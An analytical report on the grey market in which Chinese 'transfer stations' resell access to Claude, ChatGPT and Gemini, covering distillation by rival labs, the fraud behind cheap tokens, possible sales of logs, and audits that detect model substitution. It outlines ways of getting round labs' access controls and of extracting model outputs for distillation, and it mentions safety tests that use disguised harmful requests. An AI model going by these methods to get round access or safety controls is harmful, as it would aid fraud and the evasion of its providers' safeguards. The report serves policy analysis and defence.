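# Unauthorised Resale of AI Model Access and Outputs to Foreign Developers, and What It Costs Frontier Labs

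## What is sold, who is barred from buying it, and why it matters

Several of the American companies that build the most capable AI models refuse to sell access to them in China and some other countries. Resellers obtain access where it is sold and resell it in those countries, often far below list price. Many buyers use the models for ordinary tasks such as coding or translation. The American companies say that some buyers are rival AI developers who collect the models' answers in bulk and train their own models on them.

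It is easy to show that the trade exists but much harder to show what it costs the companies, because any estimate depends on several separate claims, some of which have far better evidence than others.

### How the labs sell their models

In this report, "frontier labs" refers chiefly to Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google. Their best models are closed, meaning that the trained parameters stay on servers that the lab or a partner controls, and customers send in requests and get answers back. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

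People who want to chat with a closed model or have it write code usually buy a subscription, which charges a flat monthly fee for use up to a limit. Companies that want to build the model into their own software use the API (application programming interface), which lets that software send requests to the model and receive answers. API customers pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word fragment, for both what they send and what the model writes. Labs call a request and its answer an exchange, and they report the size of suspicious campaigns in exchanges.

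Other companies often sell access to a lab's models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer models on their cloud platforms, and when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's service, the request goes to Amazon, not Anthropic. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, notes Amazon's promise not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the model's maker. Routing services such as OpenRouter also sit between customers and labs. They give software developers one connection to many models and can present their own credentials to whoever hosts the model. These arrangements are ordinary commerce, but they mean a lab may know very little about who wrote a request even when nobody has broken a rule.

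Transfer stations (in Chinese, *zhongzhuanzhan*) exploit the same gap without permission. They are resellers' servers that forward customers' requests to a model through accounts that hide who the customer is. The reseller spreads the requests over a pool of accounts, so banning one does not interrupt the service.

### Who may not buy

OpenAI's published list of countries where it supports its API omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The company warns that it may block accounts for using or offering the service outside the listed countries, so the rule covers resellers as well as customers.

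In 2024, OpenAI told developers in unsupported places that it would take extra measures to block their API traffic from 9 July, the South China Morning Post reported. Microsoft continued to serve OpenAI's models to eligible customers in Hong Kong from regions outside the city. No government had forced OpenAI to block the traffic, GZERO Media noted. The Chinese government had long blocked the ChatGPT app, but users in China could get round that block through the API until OpenAI enforced its own restrictions.

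Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies kept buying it through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates. The company argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to advance their own AI development. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in an AFP report carried by CNA, called the new rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

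These are the rules of private companies. The US Commerce Department does not treat answers from a model over an API as an item under export control, according to CNAS, so what a barred customer breaks in the first place is the lab's terms. (Fraudulent credentials may make it a crime as well.)

The labs also differ in how strictly they enforce their restrictions. People in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a virtual private network, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method, according to the article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Anthropic bans accounts it suspects are controlled by people in China, and users there often report losing Claude accounts despite taking the same precautions. This helps explain why so much of the resale trade involves Claude.

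### Access, accounts and recorded outputs

Buyers in this market pay for three different things, and it is easy to run them together.

Some buyers get a ready-made account and use it directly. Sellers offer these accounts on the shopping site Taobao and in illicit marketplaces on Telegram. Other buyers don't hold an account. They pay a transfer station, which has bought API use outside China, and send their requests through its server.

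Recorded outputs are a separate product. An operator that forwards requests can in principle read them and store them with the answers as logs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes foreign actors buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

A lab can close an account or refuse traffic that it recognises as coming from a transfer station. It has no such control over logs, because the model has already answered and their buyer never contacts the lab. A developer could therefore train on Claude's answers without appearing anywhere in Anthropic's records.

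### Ordinary use and distillation

A programmer in Hangzhou who pays a transfer station for model access to fix a bug breaks the lab's terms but does not train a model. The labs' complaint about rivals concerns distillation, which is a different use.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In the simplest case, a developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The technique is common and often licensed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post that accused three Chinese labs, calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and notes that labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI has offered business customers tools for distillation, and the Allen Institute for AI used it in developing its open model Olmo 3. Borrowing goes both ways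 between America and China. Thinking Machines, an American company, reportedly used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to help generate early training data for its Inkling model. Distillation becomes unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms. OpenAI's terms, for example, generally forbid using outputs to build a competing model.

Labs and officials call the unauthorised kind "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack", but their definitions differ. The definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* covers any systematic, unauthorised use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also requires a covert campaign on an industrial scale. CNAS limits the term to work on behalf of a foreign adversary or a company under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that systematically trained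 on GPT's answers against OpenAI's terms would therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

Distillation traffic is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any bank might send. A campaign becomes recognisable when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. Resellers can obscure this pattern by mixing in other traffic. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A count of fraudulent accounts is therefore a better measure of the resale trade than of distillation. If a reseller keeps logs and sells them, a programmer's debugging session can also become training data, whatever the programmer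 intended.

### Four claims that have to hold

For resale to weaken a lab's position by way of distillation, four things have to be true:

1. Access reaches barred buyers at scale.
2. Outputs reach model developers, who train on them.
3. The training makes their models better than they would otherwise have been.
4. The improvement costs the labs revenue or lead.

(Resale can also hurt a lab directly, if the reseller's customers use capacity that nobody has fully paid for. That depends on how the reseller gets its accounts, and no rival model need come into it.)

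The claim that access reaches barred buyers is the best supported. Market investigators can examine storefronts, prices and sales counts, and labs can examine their own account records. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the three campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Model substitution, in which a seller charges for one model and serves answers from a cheaper one, complicates the claim. A customer who pays for Claude but receives another model has not gained access to Claude, so technical audits of what resellers deliver also bear on this claim.

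A lab can see developers collecting its model's outputs, but it can't see whether they train on them. Anthropic attributed the three campaigns against it using internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, in some cases with corroboration from other companies. This is evidence of who requested the outputs, but any record of how they were used would be on the developer's own machines. Chinese documents, published datasets and the behaviour of finished models can provide some evidence of training, although two models may give similar answers without one having learned from the other. In October 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot faced new allegations, but IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted that no independent publication of server logs, account records or training data had established them. Moonshot has previously denied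 developing its models through distillation, and China has publicly rejected the American claims.

The claim about improvement is the hardest to test because it compares a real model with one that nobody built. According to CNAS, a direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts would need the developer's baseline model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is scattered across several American hosts, and they have none of these. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

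Comparing finished models does not solve the problem. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of coding and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a company with limited means working on commercially useful skills first. Smaller controlled experiments are more informative because the experimenter knows what went into training, though their results may not carry over to the largest models. The gain from distillation probably also varies a good deal by skill. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert calls the benefits "very jagged". He writes that they are large where a lab has no full training pipeline of its own for some capability, but that most distillation is the more mundane work of refining existing data.

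CNAS still infers a real benefit, reasoning that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not keep investing in something that did not benefit them. This is a fair argument that the companies expect to gain, but it does not show how much. Where the data is cheap, even a small gain would justify collecting it.

On the last claim, about revenue and lead, the clearest figures so far concern the cost of enforcing the bar. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the ownership rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as CNA relayed. In October 2026 the company acknowledged that its newer safeguards had meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Distillers had therefore been paying customers, at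 least in part. The labs fear losing a different group, customers who choose a cheaper rival because distillation has made it good enough, and records of fraudulent accounts do not show that loss.

Anthropic and OpenAI give at least as much weight to safety. A distilled model may acquire skills in cyberattack or biology without the original's safeguards, and if the new model is open-weight, anyone can download it. Anthropic adds that observers mistake progress made through distillation for proof that American controls on chip exports have failed. Both arguments depend on distillation improving the new model, not on the labs losing money. However, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse.

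### The main events

Since September 2025, labs have responded through the design of their products as well as their terms of sale. The autumn 2026 changes focus on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model produces before its answer. Distillers value these traces more than the answers, and labs now mostly hide or summarise them. Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes similar protections for GPT-6.2 models. Both the figures and the methods come from the labs' own testing.

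The US government's November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It does not ban reselling models. The "remote access" in the rule's title generally means renting the use of chips in someone else's data centre, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, and a customer who buys a model's answers is not renting chips in that sense. The rule is still relevant to distillation because a developer needs computing power to train on the answers it has collected.

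| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2025 | Anthropic bars organisations majority-owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate | Anthropic |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude | Anthropic |
| 23 April 2026 | A White House memorandum, NSTM-4, accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation | CNAS |
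| 12 October 2026 | Anthropic reports on new protections against distillation of Claude | Anthropic |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department releases its rule on remote access to advanced chips | The National Law Review |
| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI reports stronger protection of reasoning traces in its GPT-6.2 models | OpenAI |

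## What investigators found in the resale market

Resellers of Claude and ChatGPT advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, so outsiders can study the trade without seeing a lab's records. They read storefronts and forums, talk to buyers and sellers, and scan the internet for the software resellers run. This work gives a good picture of how the trade operates and what resellers charge. There is much less evidence about how large the trade is or how much of it is used to train rival models.

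### Who investigated, and how

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the resale market. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote it for the newsletter ChinaTalk in May, using desk research and informal conversations. Her description of the buyers comes from those conversations, and she doesn't say how many people she spoke to.

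Before writing *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Matt Lenhard (2026) worked as a software engineer on an AI gateway, a service that passes customers' requests on to models. People kept abusing the gateway to get free tokens. For the study, he tracked advertised prices at 49 transfer stations and read a Chinese forum where operators discuss their methods. Anyone can check the advertised prices, but his account of the methods draws on fewer sources. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who blogged about the study under the same title, identifies a single forum thread as the principal source for that account.

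Researchers at CNAS used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find servers running two open-source programs popular with transfer stations. Compared with similar tools, these programs turned up disproportionately often in Hong Kong and Singapore, and the researchers reasonably inferred that both cities are hubs of the trade. However, Lenhard points out that many companies run the same programs to share their own accounts among staff, and this kind of scan can't distinguish those companies from resellers.

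*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026, examines individual operators and Taobao listings. It gives customer numbers and daily volumes for some operators, although at least one figure is the operator's own claim.

Journalists have reported more about the buyers. WIRED interviewed academics and engineers at several technology companies in China for *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, published in June. They said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Researchers also shared with WIRED a set of Telegram channels where sellers offered paid Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini subscriptions, according to the version of the article published by Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-scam group.

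The best-known detail about the trade comes from The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October. According to one occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian District, six of its roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to American models. Other reports repeat this detail, but they rely on the same person's count. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, by Tal Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao (Lawfare, 2026), opens with the six tenants but does not mention the occupant. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* takes the figure from The Chosun, a South Korean newspaper.

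The other investigations also overlap. WIRED quotes Qian, while CNAS cites her work and repeats a finding of the House Committee. Where their findings agree, they may come from the same source.

### Suppliers, stations and buyers

Qian and Lenhard describe much the same chain, which begins with people who supply accounts. Some merchants register accounts in bulk or buy them from others, and separate businesses provide the foreign phone numbers and payment cards that registration requires. Other suppliers work on a larger scale. DT Next, again relaying The Chosun, describes resellers who register shell companies outside China, some in the United States, to obtain corporate contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, one transfer station appears to use accounts tied to American universities.

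Lenhard treats the operators who pool these accounts into a steady service as a separate layer. They gather dozens or hundreds of accounts, move traffic to other accounts when a lab flags one, and sell the combined capacity through a single connection. A pool may also include access taken from other companies' products. If a shop's website has a poorly protected support chatbot, for example, an operator can send strangers' requests through it, and the shop pays for the answers.

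Transfer stations buy from the pools, though many operators run both. The station is the part customers see. It has a Chinese-language site, bills in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and often offers support in a WeChat group. Stations compete mainly on price, and Lenhard found comparison sites and affiliate programmes that help customers choose among them. Some stations sell mostly to other sellers. The House Committee describes one wholesaler that supplies more than 70 smaller operators. Below them, sub-resellers buy access in bulk and repackage it for individuals on Taobao.

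The buyers Qian lists are students, professors, hobbyists, independent programmers and technology workers, along with companies that route internal work through a station or build the resold access into their own products. *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa's article in The Information, adds large technology firms and start-ups.

The House Committee writes that one station serves Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Tsinghua University and Peking University. CNAS reports a similar list of companies as the station's own claim, which is the safer reading because a grey-market seller has an obvious reason to advertise respectable clients. According to the Committee, the station's website also promotes "model distillation training" as a use of its service. This is decent evidence that the operator wants distillers as customers, but it doesn't show how many it has.

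### Why closing one operator changes little

Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain. Most participants own one or two links and trade with the rest. When a station closes, its customers can go to a competitor, and the people who sold it accounts can sell to other buyers. Qian estimates that suppliers can help set up a replacement within hours.

The software is free, and users had copied or modified the two main programs about 11,000 times on GitHub when the House Committee counted. Operators also plan for losses. CNAS found one that lists "ban cost" next to its ordinary business expenses. Anthropic told WIRED that it uses a changing set of detection systems against unauthorised access and has worked to disrupt the proxy networks that serve China. But it can disrupt many networks and still face a similar number the following month.

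The trade may be hard to eliminate, but closing certain companies could still disrupt it. If one wholesaler really supplies more than 70 stations, its closure would interrupt all of them until they found another source. Transfer stations also risk punishment in China, which requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, because they generally do neither. Qian writes that small stations tend to escape punishment, but that the risk grows with the business.

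### How the price falls so far below list

Qian found that stations usually charge 1 yuan for tokens officially priced at $1, and she puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent. Lenhard reports steeper discounts, with medians of 94.1 to 97.8 percent at the ten cheapest of his 49 stations. He also describes a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. He presents this as about $0.13 of usage per $1 spent, but it works out to 0.13 yuan per dollar of list-price credit. These are advertised prices, which don't show whether buyers receive the advertised model.

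Sellers get tokens cheaply in several ways. The most ordinary is to share a subscription. Anthropic charges a flat $200 a month for its Max plan, and a heavy user can consume far more than $200 worth of tokens at API prices, so a seller divides one plan among several customers. Sellers also collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts, buy other people's unused allowances, and resell access that companies or universities obtained at a discount.

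Fraud can bring sellers' costs close to zero. Some pay with stolen cards, and others use the service and then reverse the charge. Nobody has established how much of the supply comes from fraud, and Qian calls the share difficult to verify. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* notes that forum users who alleged the use of stolen payment details offered no evidence of how common it was. In at least one court case, filed in December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that, according to CNAS, resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

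A seller can also substitute a cheaper model, which technical audits have caught some stations doing, or charge for more tokens than the job needed. The extra charges are not always deliberate. Labs charge much less for recently sent text that the server has cached. When a station moves a customer to another account, the customer loses the cache and pays the full rate for the same text again. Qian couldn't tell from outside how much of this was accidental and how much was padding. Either way, a customer can get a low price per token and still pay more for the finished work.

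### What a $100 purchase requires of the seller

Simple arithmetic shows how cheap the supply has to be. Suppose a customer buys tokens with a list price of $100 at Qian's rate of 1 yuan per dollar. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- **Exchange rate:** 7 yuan to the dollar. This is a round number, not the market rate on a particular date.
- **Delivery:** the customer receives the full $100 worth of tokens.
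- **Overheads:** the station spends a fifth of its takings on servers, payment fees and support. This share is invented for the example.
- **Other income:** the station earns nothing from logs or anything else.

The customer pays 100 yuan, or $14.29, which is 86 percent below list price. (At 6.8 yuan to the dollar the price would be $14.71, and at 7.2 it would be $13.89.) After overheads of $2.86, the station has $11.43 left to pay for the tokens, and it keeps whatever it doesn't spend as profit. To break even, it must get each dollar's worth of tokens at list price for about 11 cents.

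| Source of the tokens | What the seller needs in order to break even |
|---|---|
| API access at list price | Impossible: the seller loses $88.57 |
| API access at a corporate discount | A discount of about 89 percent |
| $5 free credits | Twenty accounts that cost no more than 57 cents each to obtain |
| $200 monthly subscriptions | At least $1,750 of list-price use from each one before it ends or the lab bans it |
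| API access at list price, mixed with a substitute model that costs nothing | The genuine model for no more than about 11 percent of the tokens, by value |

A corporate discount alone can hardly explain the price, though it could contribute. Free credits and shared subscriptions could plausibly explain it, provided the accounts are cheap and last long enough, which is also why modest obstacles matter. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) summarises Lenhard's advice to companies as raising the fraudster's costs, because the business depends on free or nearly free tokens. Accounts cost 57 cents each, so adding a dollar to the cost of registering one would turn a profitable free credit into a loss.

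Lenhard's cheapest offers are harder to explain. At the rate of the 425-yuan package, the same $100 of tokens would sell for $1.82, and a $200 subscription would have to yield about $13,700 of list-price use to cover its cost. A seller charging so little is probably not relying on subscriptions it paid for, and may be getting tokens through fraud, supplying a different model from the one advertised, or earning money elsewhere.

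### Whether the logs are the real product

Qian reports that several Chinese developers have claimed that stations use cheap access to attract customers and make their profit by selling the logs. Qian argues that a station needs this income to charge as little as 10 or 5 percent of the official price.

When a programmer uses Claude on a large project, the station's server handles the questions, the relevant code, the model's successive attempts and often some sign of which attempt worked. A developer could use logs of this material for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The logs could be valuable for this because they contain real tasks, which are hard to invent.

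Qian writes that it remains unverified whether stations systematically collect and sell these records, and to whom. Later in the same article, she states that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which is stronger than the evidence she gives. She points to datasets of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Their publishers don't make clear where the outputs came from. The datasets show that people collect and distribute Claude's answers, but not that a transfer station supplied them, because anyone with an account could have collected them.

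The low prices are also weak evidence that sellers keep logs. A seller that has stolen access or delivers a cheap substitute can charge 5 percent of the list price and make a profit without keeping any.

A sensible buyer would also pay only so much for logs. In the example above, a station that bought its tokens at list price would need $88.57 from the logs of a $100 purchase. But an AI developer could pay the station $14.29 for $100 worth of answers to questions it chose itself. It would pay more for a stranger's logs only if real users' work taught its model something that its own questions couldn't. A station could sell the same logs to several developers, so the income might still be substantial. Even so, log sales look more like extra income for a station with cheap tokens than a substitute for having them.

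Not every seller has logs to sell. CNAS notes that a seller who only hands over login credentials may see very little of what customers do with them.

Lenhard quotes two forum posts that sound more definite, both from the same pseudonymous account. In one, the account's owner claims that companies with strong programming skills are all distilling Claude, and that specialised middlemen serve an industry worth billions of yuan. In the other, the owner claims that many distillers have made millions. The owner declined to name any Chinese company. Even if true, these claims would not establish a trade in logs, because they concern the use of Claude to train other models, which a developer can do with access it buys directly.

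The log purchases that Tom's Hardware relayed from Bloomberg are more relevant, but those logs recorded conversations through legitimate accounts, so they may not have come from transfer stations. Some stations plausibly sell logs too, but the claim that logs are the trade's main source of profit is based on what developers tell one another.

Retellings tend to omit this uncertainty. A separate Lawfare article, for example, lists the sale of logs to Chinese model makers among the ways that stations keep their prices down, without indicating that this is unverified.

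### The House Committee's finding on Chinese carriers

The House Committee also raises the possibility that the Chinese state can read what passes through the stations. It found that all the operators and resellers it identified send traffic over networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom. In 2021 and 2022, American regulators revoked both companies' authority to operate in the United States on national security grounds. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the security services. The Committee concludes from this that every prompt and answer on these networks is accessible to entities answerable to the state, and that the networks funnel useful data to Chinese labs.

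The routing through China Telecom and China Unicom is plausible. They are two of China's three big state-owned carriers, and a business with customers in mainland China would have trouble avoiding them. For the same reason, the finding is weak evidence about resellers in particular.

It is less certain that the carriers can read the traffic. Requests to a model are normally encrypted in transit, so a carrier can see where they go and how much data they contain, but ordinarily not the text. The station's operator does have the text and is also bound by Chinese law, so an intelligence service could ask the operator for the prompts. The security concern is therefore reasonable even if the carriers can read nothing. A record of which networks carried the traffic can't establish the separate claim that the data then reaches AI labs.

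The House Select Committee on the CCP returned to the carriers in August with *Stranger Pings* (2026), which concluded that their American subsidiaries are not truly independent of their parent companies. The investigation drew on subpoenaed company records, eight sworn interviews and network data, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*. Beijing disputes the report. Its findings concern the carriers' presence in the United States, so they don't strengthen the case about resold AI access.

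### Who gets hurt

Buyers face the most obvious risks. A customer may pay for one model and get another, and usually notices only when a difficult task goes badly. Programmers may also give their employer's code to an unknown operator. Chinese developers warn one another that someone could use leaked prompts for targeted fraud or blackmail, according to Qian, and some have built their own relays to avoid this. Cheated customers have little chance of redress, because the purchase broke the lab's terms and the seller was probably running an unregistered service.

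Some labs now ask certain customers for an identity document and a live selfie, which has created demand for real people to pass these checks. Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people willing to complete a check in person. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research and gives no figure for how often it happens. As a precedent, she cites Worldcoin, a project that verified people by scanning their irises. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30 on the black market.

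A person who accepts such an offer may lose much more than they were paid. The broker can sell the same face and document to someone who opens a fraudulent bank account, leaving the person in the photograph to face the debts and police inquiries. The merchants who supply this trade with phone numbers and stolen cards can also supply other scammers, so money spent on cheap Claude access may help keep them in business.

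Companies that build products on AI models also lose money. Lenhard heard from friends about firms losing millions of dollars a day to token abuse, although he names none of them. Willison writes that the market has made him more cautious about putting his own applications online, and he wants labs to let customers set a spending limit at which an application stops working.

### How large the trade is

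DT Next, citing The Chosun, says "tens of thousands" of such resellers reportedly exist across China, but it doesn't explain who counted them or what qualified as one. If the number includes every individual who sells a few accounts on Taobao, it may well be right, but it would be almost useless for estimating how many tokens they sell. If it includes only companies like the tenants of the Haidian building, the industry would be far larger.

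Sales counts are firmer but still hard to interpret. The House Committee found top Claude listings on Taobao that showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. CNAS reports that the leading reseller of Claude access had passed 50,000 transactions. These may well be the same listing, so adding the two figures could count the same sales twice. A transaction could also be anything from a small trial to a month's subscription.

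The largest figure for a single business is the House Committee's estimate that the wholesaler with more than 70 client stations handles over $1 million of API usage a day. If the Committee valued that usage at list price and the wholesaler charged 1 yuan per dollar, its takings would be about $143,000 a day at the exchange rate assumed above, or some $52 million a year rather than $365 million. A wholesaler would probably charge less than 1 yuan per dollar. Multiplying the takings by the number of wholesalers, which is unknown, would not give the size of the market. The same tokens may pass from a pool to a wholesaler, then to a station and a sub-reseller, so adding up every sale would count them several times.

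Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Some of that use probably comes from China, since CNAS found so much of the relay software in Singapore and Qian reached Claude from the mainland through a Singapore connection. Singapore also has many legitimate users, and the figure doesn't separate them from people connecting from elsewhere.

Estimating how much of the traffic is used for training is harder still. A storefront shows the price and perhaps the number of sales, and a scan shows that a server exists, but neither shows what customers ask. The station's operator can read the requests but may not know how the answers are used. Lenhard names low prices, access from a blocked country and distillation as the three main reasons for buying, but he has no figures for how much of the traffic each accounts for.

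## Tests of whether resold access delivers the model named

A buyer who pays a reseller for Claude receives text and a model name, and the reseller's server controls both. Outsiders can test whether the model is the one named by sending the same questions to the reseller and to the lab's official API and comparing the answers. Several research groups have done this since 2025 and found that much resold access behaves differently from the official model, but this doesn't always mean that the seller swapped the model.

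### The CISPA audit

Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security carried out the best-known audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They found 17 unofficial services that academics had used in a total of 187 published papers. Fifteen of the 17 took payment through an individual rather than a company, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

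The researchers tested only three of the 17 services, which they call A, E and H, although Qian writes that they audited all 17. These three were among the most popular, stayed online throughout the study and sold GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each service, comparing 24 endpoints with the official ones. They tested no Claude models. The services also charged far more than the transfer stations Qian describes. For GPT and Gemini models, H charged 9 percent more than the official price and E charged just under 30 percent less.

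The researchers first compared scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a medical licensing exam (MedQA) and a legal reasoning task, averaging three runs of each. On mathematics and science, E scored an average of 2.64 percentage points below the official models, and A scored 9.81 below. Scores fell most for models that reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower on the mathematics test through A than through Google.

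The result people quote most often is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, which scored 83.82 percent on the medical exam through the official API and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. When the CISPA researchers checked which known model the answers most resembled, all three resellers' endpoints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. They suggest that the resellers supplied the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Qian, who gives the resold score as 37.00 percent, instead cites the result as an example of model swapping.

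A lack of reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the resellers' scores of about 37 percent. DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without extended reasoning, scored about 73 percent on the same exam through its official API. The resellers may also have cut off long inputs or added their own instructions. Their three scores were within a percentage point of one another, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier.

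To compare safety, the researchers sent harmful requests disguised in four ways and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.67, where a higher score means more harm. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the resold versions are safer, since a model that can't understand a disguised request won't give a useful harmful answer. For other models, the resold versions scored higher in some cases and lower in others. Because of these differences, safety researchers who use a reseller may publish results that don't hold for the lab's model.

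The check that matched those endpoints to Gemini 2.5 Flash is called fingerprinting. An auditor sends a service a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with a library of answers from known models. The CISPA researchers used the tool LLMmap and a library of answers from 60 models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the seller named.

Some of these failures look like substitution. DeepSeek-Reasoner, bought through A, matched DeepSeek-Chat, and its mathematics score fell by 38.89 points, as one would expect if the seller had supplied the non-reasoning version. GPT-4o-mini, bought through H, matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B itself, it did almost as well as GPT-4o-mini on the science questions but much worse on the mathematics, so a buyer who checked only the science score would not have noticed a difference.

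Other failures are weaker evidence that a different model was sold. The endpoints sold as GPT-5 at A and E both matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model, yet their mathematics scores dropped by only 2 to 8 points. A model that small should have done far worse. In four more of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one sold, which a seller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. Although 45.83 percent of endpoints failed this one test, the share that supplied a different model may well be lower.

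### A worked example of a two-sample test

An auditor who uses a two-sample test doesn't need a library of known models. The test takes a set of answers from each service and calculates how likely the two sets would be to differ as much as they do if the same model had produced both.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use very simple questions for this, such as asking a model to pick one option from a short list. Models have habits that show up here. When people ask for a random number, for example, each model tends to favour certain numbers. Suppose an auditor asks each service 50 times to choose A or B and gets these answers (the numbers are invented):

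| | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Official API | 35 | 15 |
| Reseller | 20 | 30 |

If both services run the same model with the same settings, they choose A at the same underlying rate, and the best estimate of that rate is 55 in 100. The two samples would still differ somewhat by chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or about 0.10, so a gap of 10 percentage points would be unremarkable. The observed gap is 30 points (70 percent against 40), or three standard errors. A gap at least that large would occur by chance only about once in 400 tries, so the auditor can reasonably conclude that the two services differ.

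Miao and colleagues combine the results of five questions and 250 requests to the reseller. They estimate that this costs less than five cents. The CISPA researchers used an older method from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares whole answers character by character. They found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons (19 of 22 at A, 14 of 22 at H and 7 of 22 at E).

### When the tests fail

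A seller can make substitution much harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. Suppose the reseller in the example sends a fifth of its requests to a substitute that picks A 40 percent of the time, and the rest to the real model, which picks A 70 percent of the time. The auditor would then expect A in 64 percent of the reseller's answers, 6 points below the real model's rate. With samples of 50, a gap that small could easily arise by chance. The auditor would need almost 1,000 answers from each service for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

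Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, simulated partial substitution by mixing real answers from GPT-6 Astra and cheaper models. When they replaced about a quarter of Astra's answers with ones from Claude Haiku 4.5, their test detected the substitution every time. When the replacements came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as Astra, the test detected it only 4 percent of the time. Some newer methods, including the one in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), are designed to estimate the share of requests sent to a substitute.

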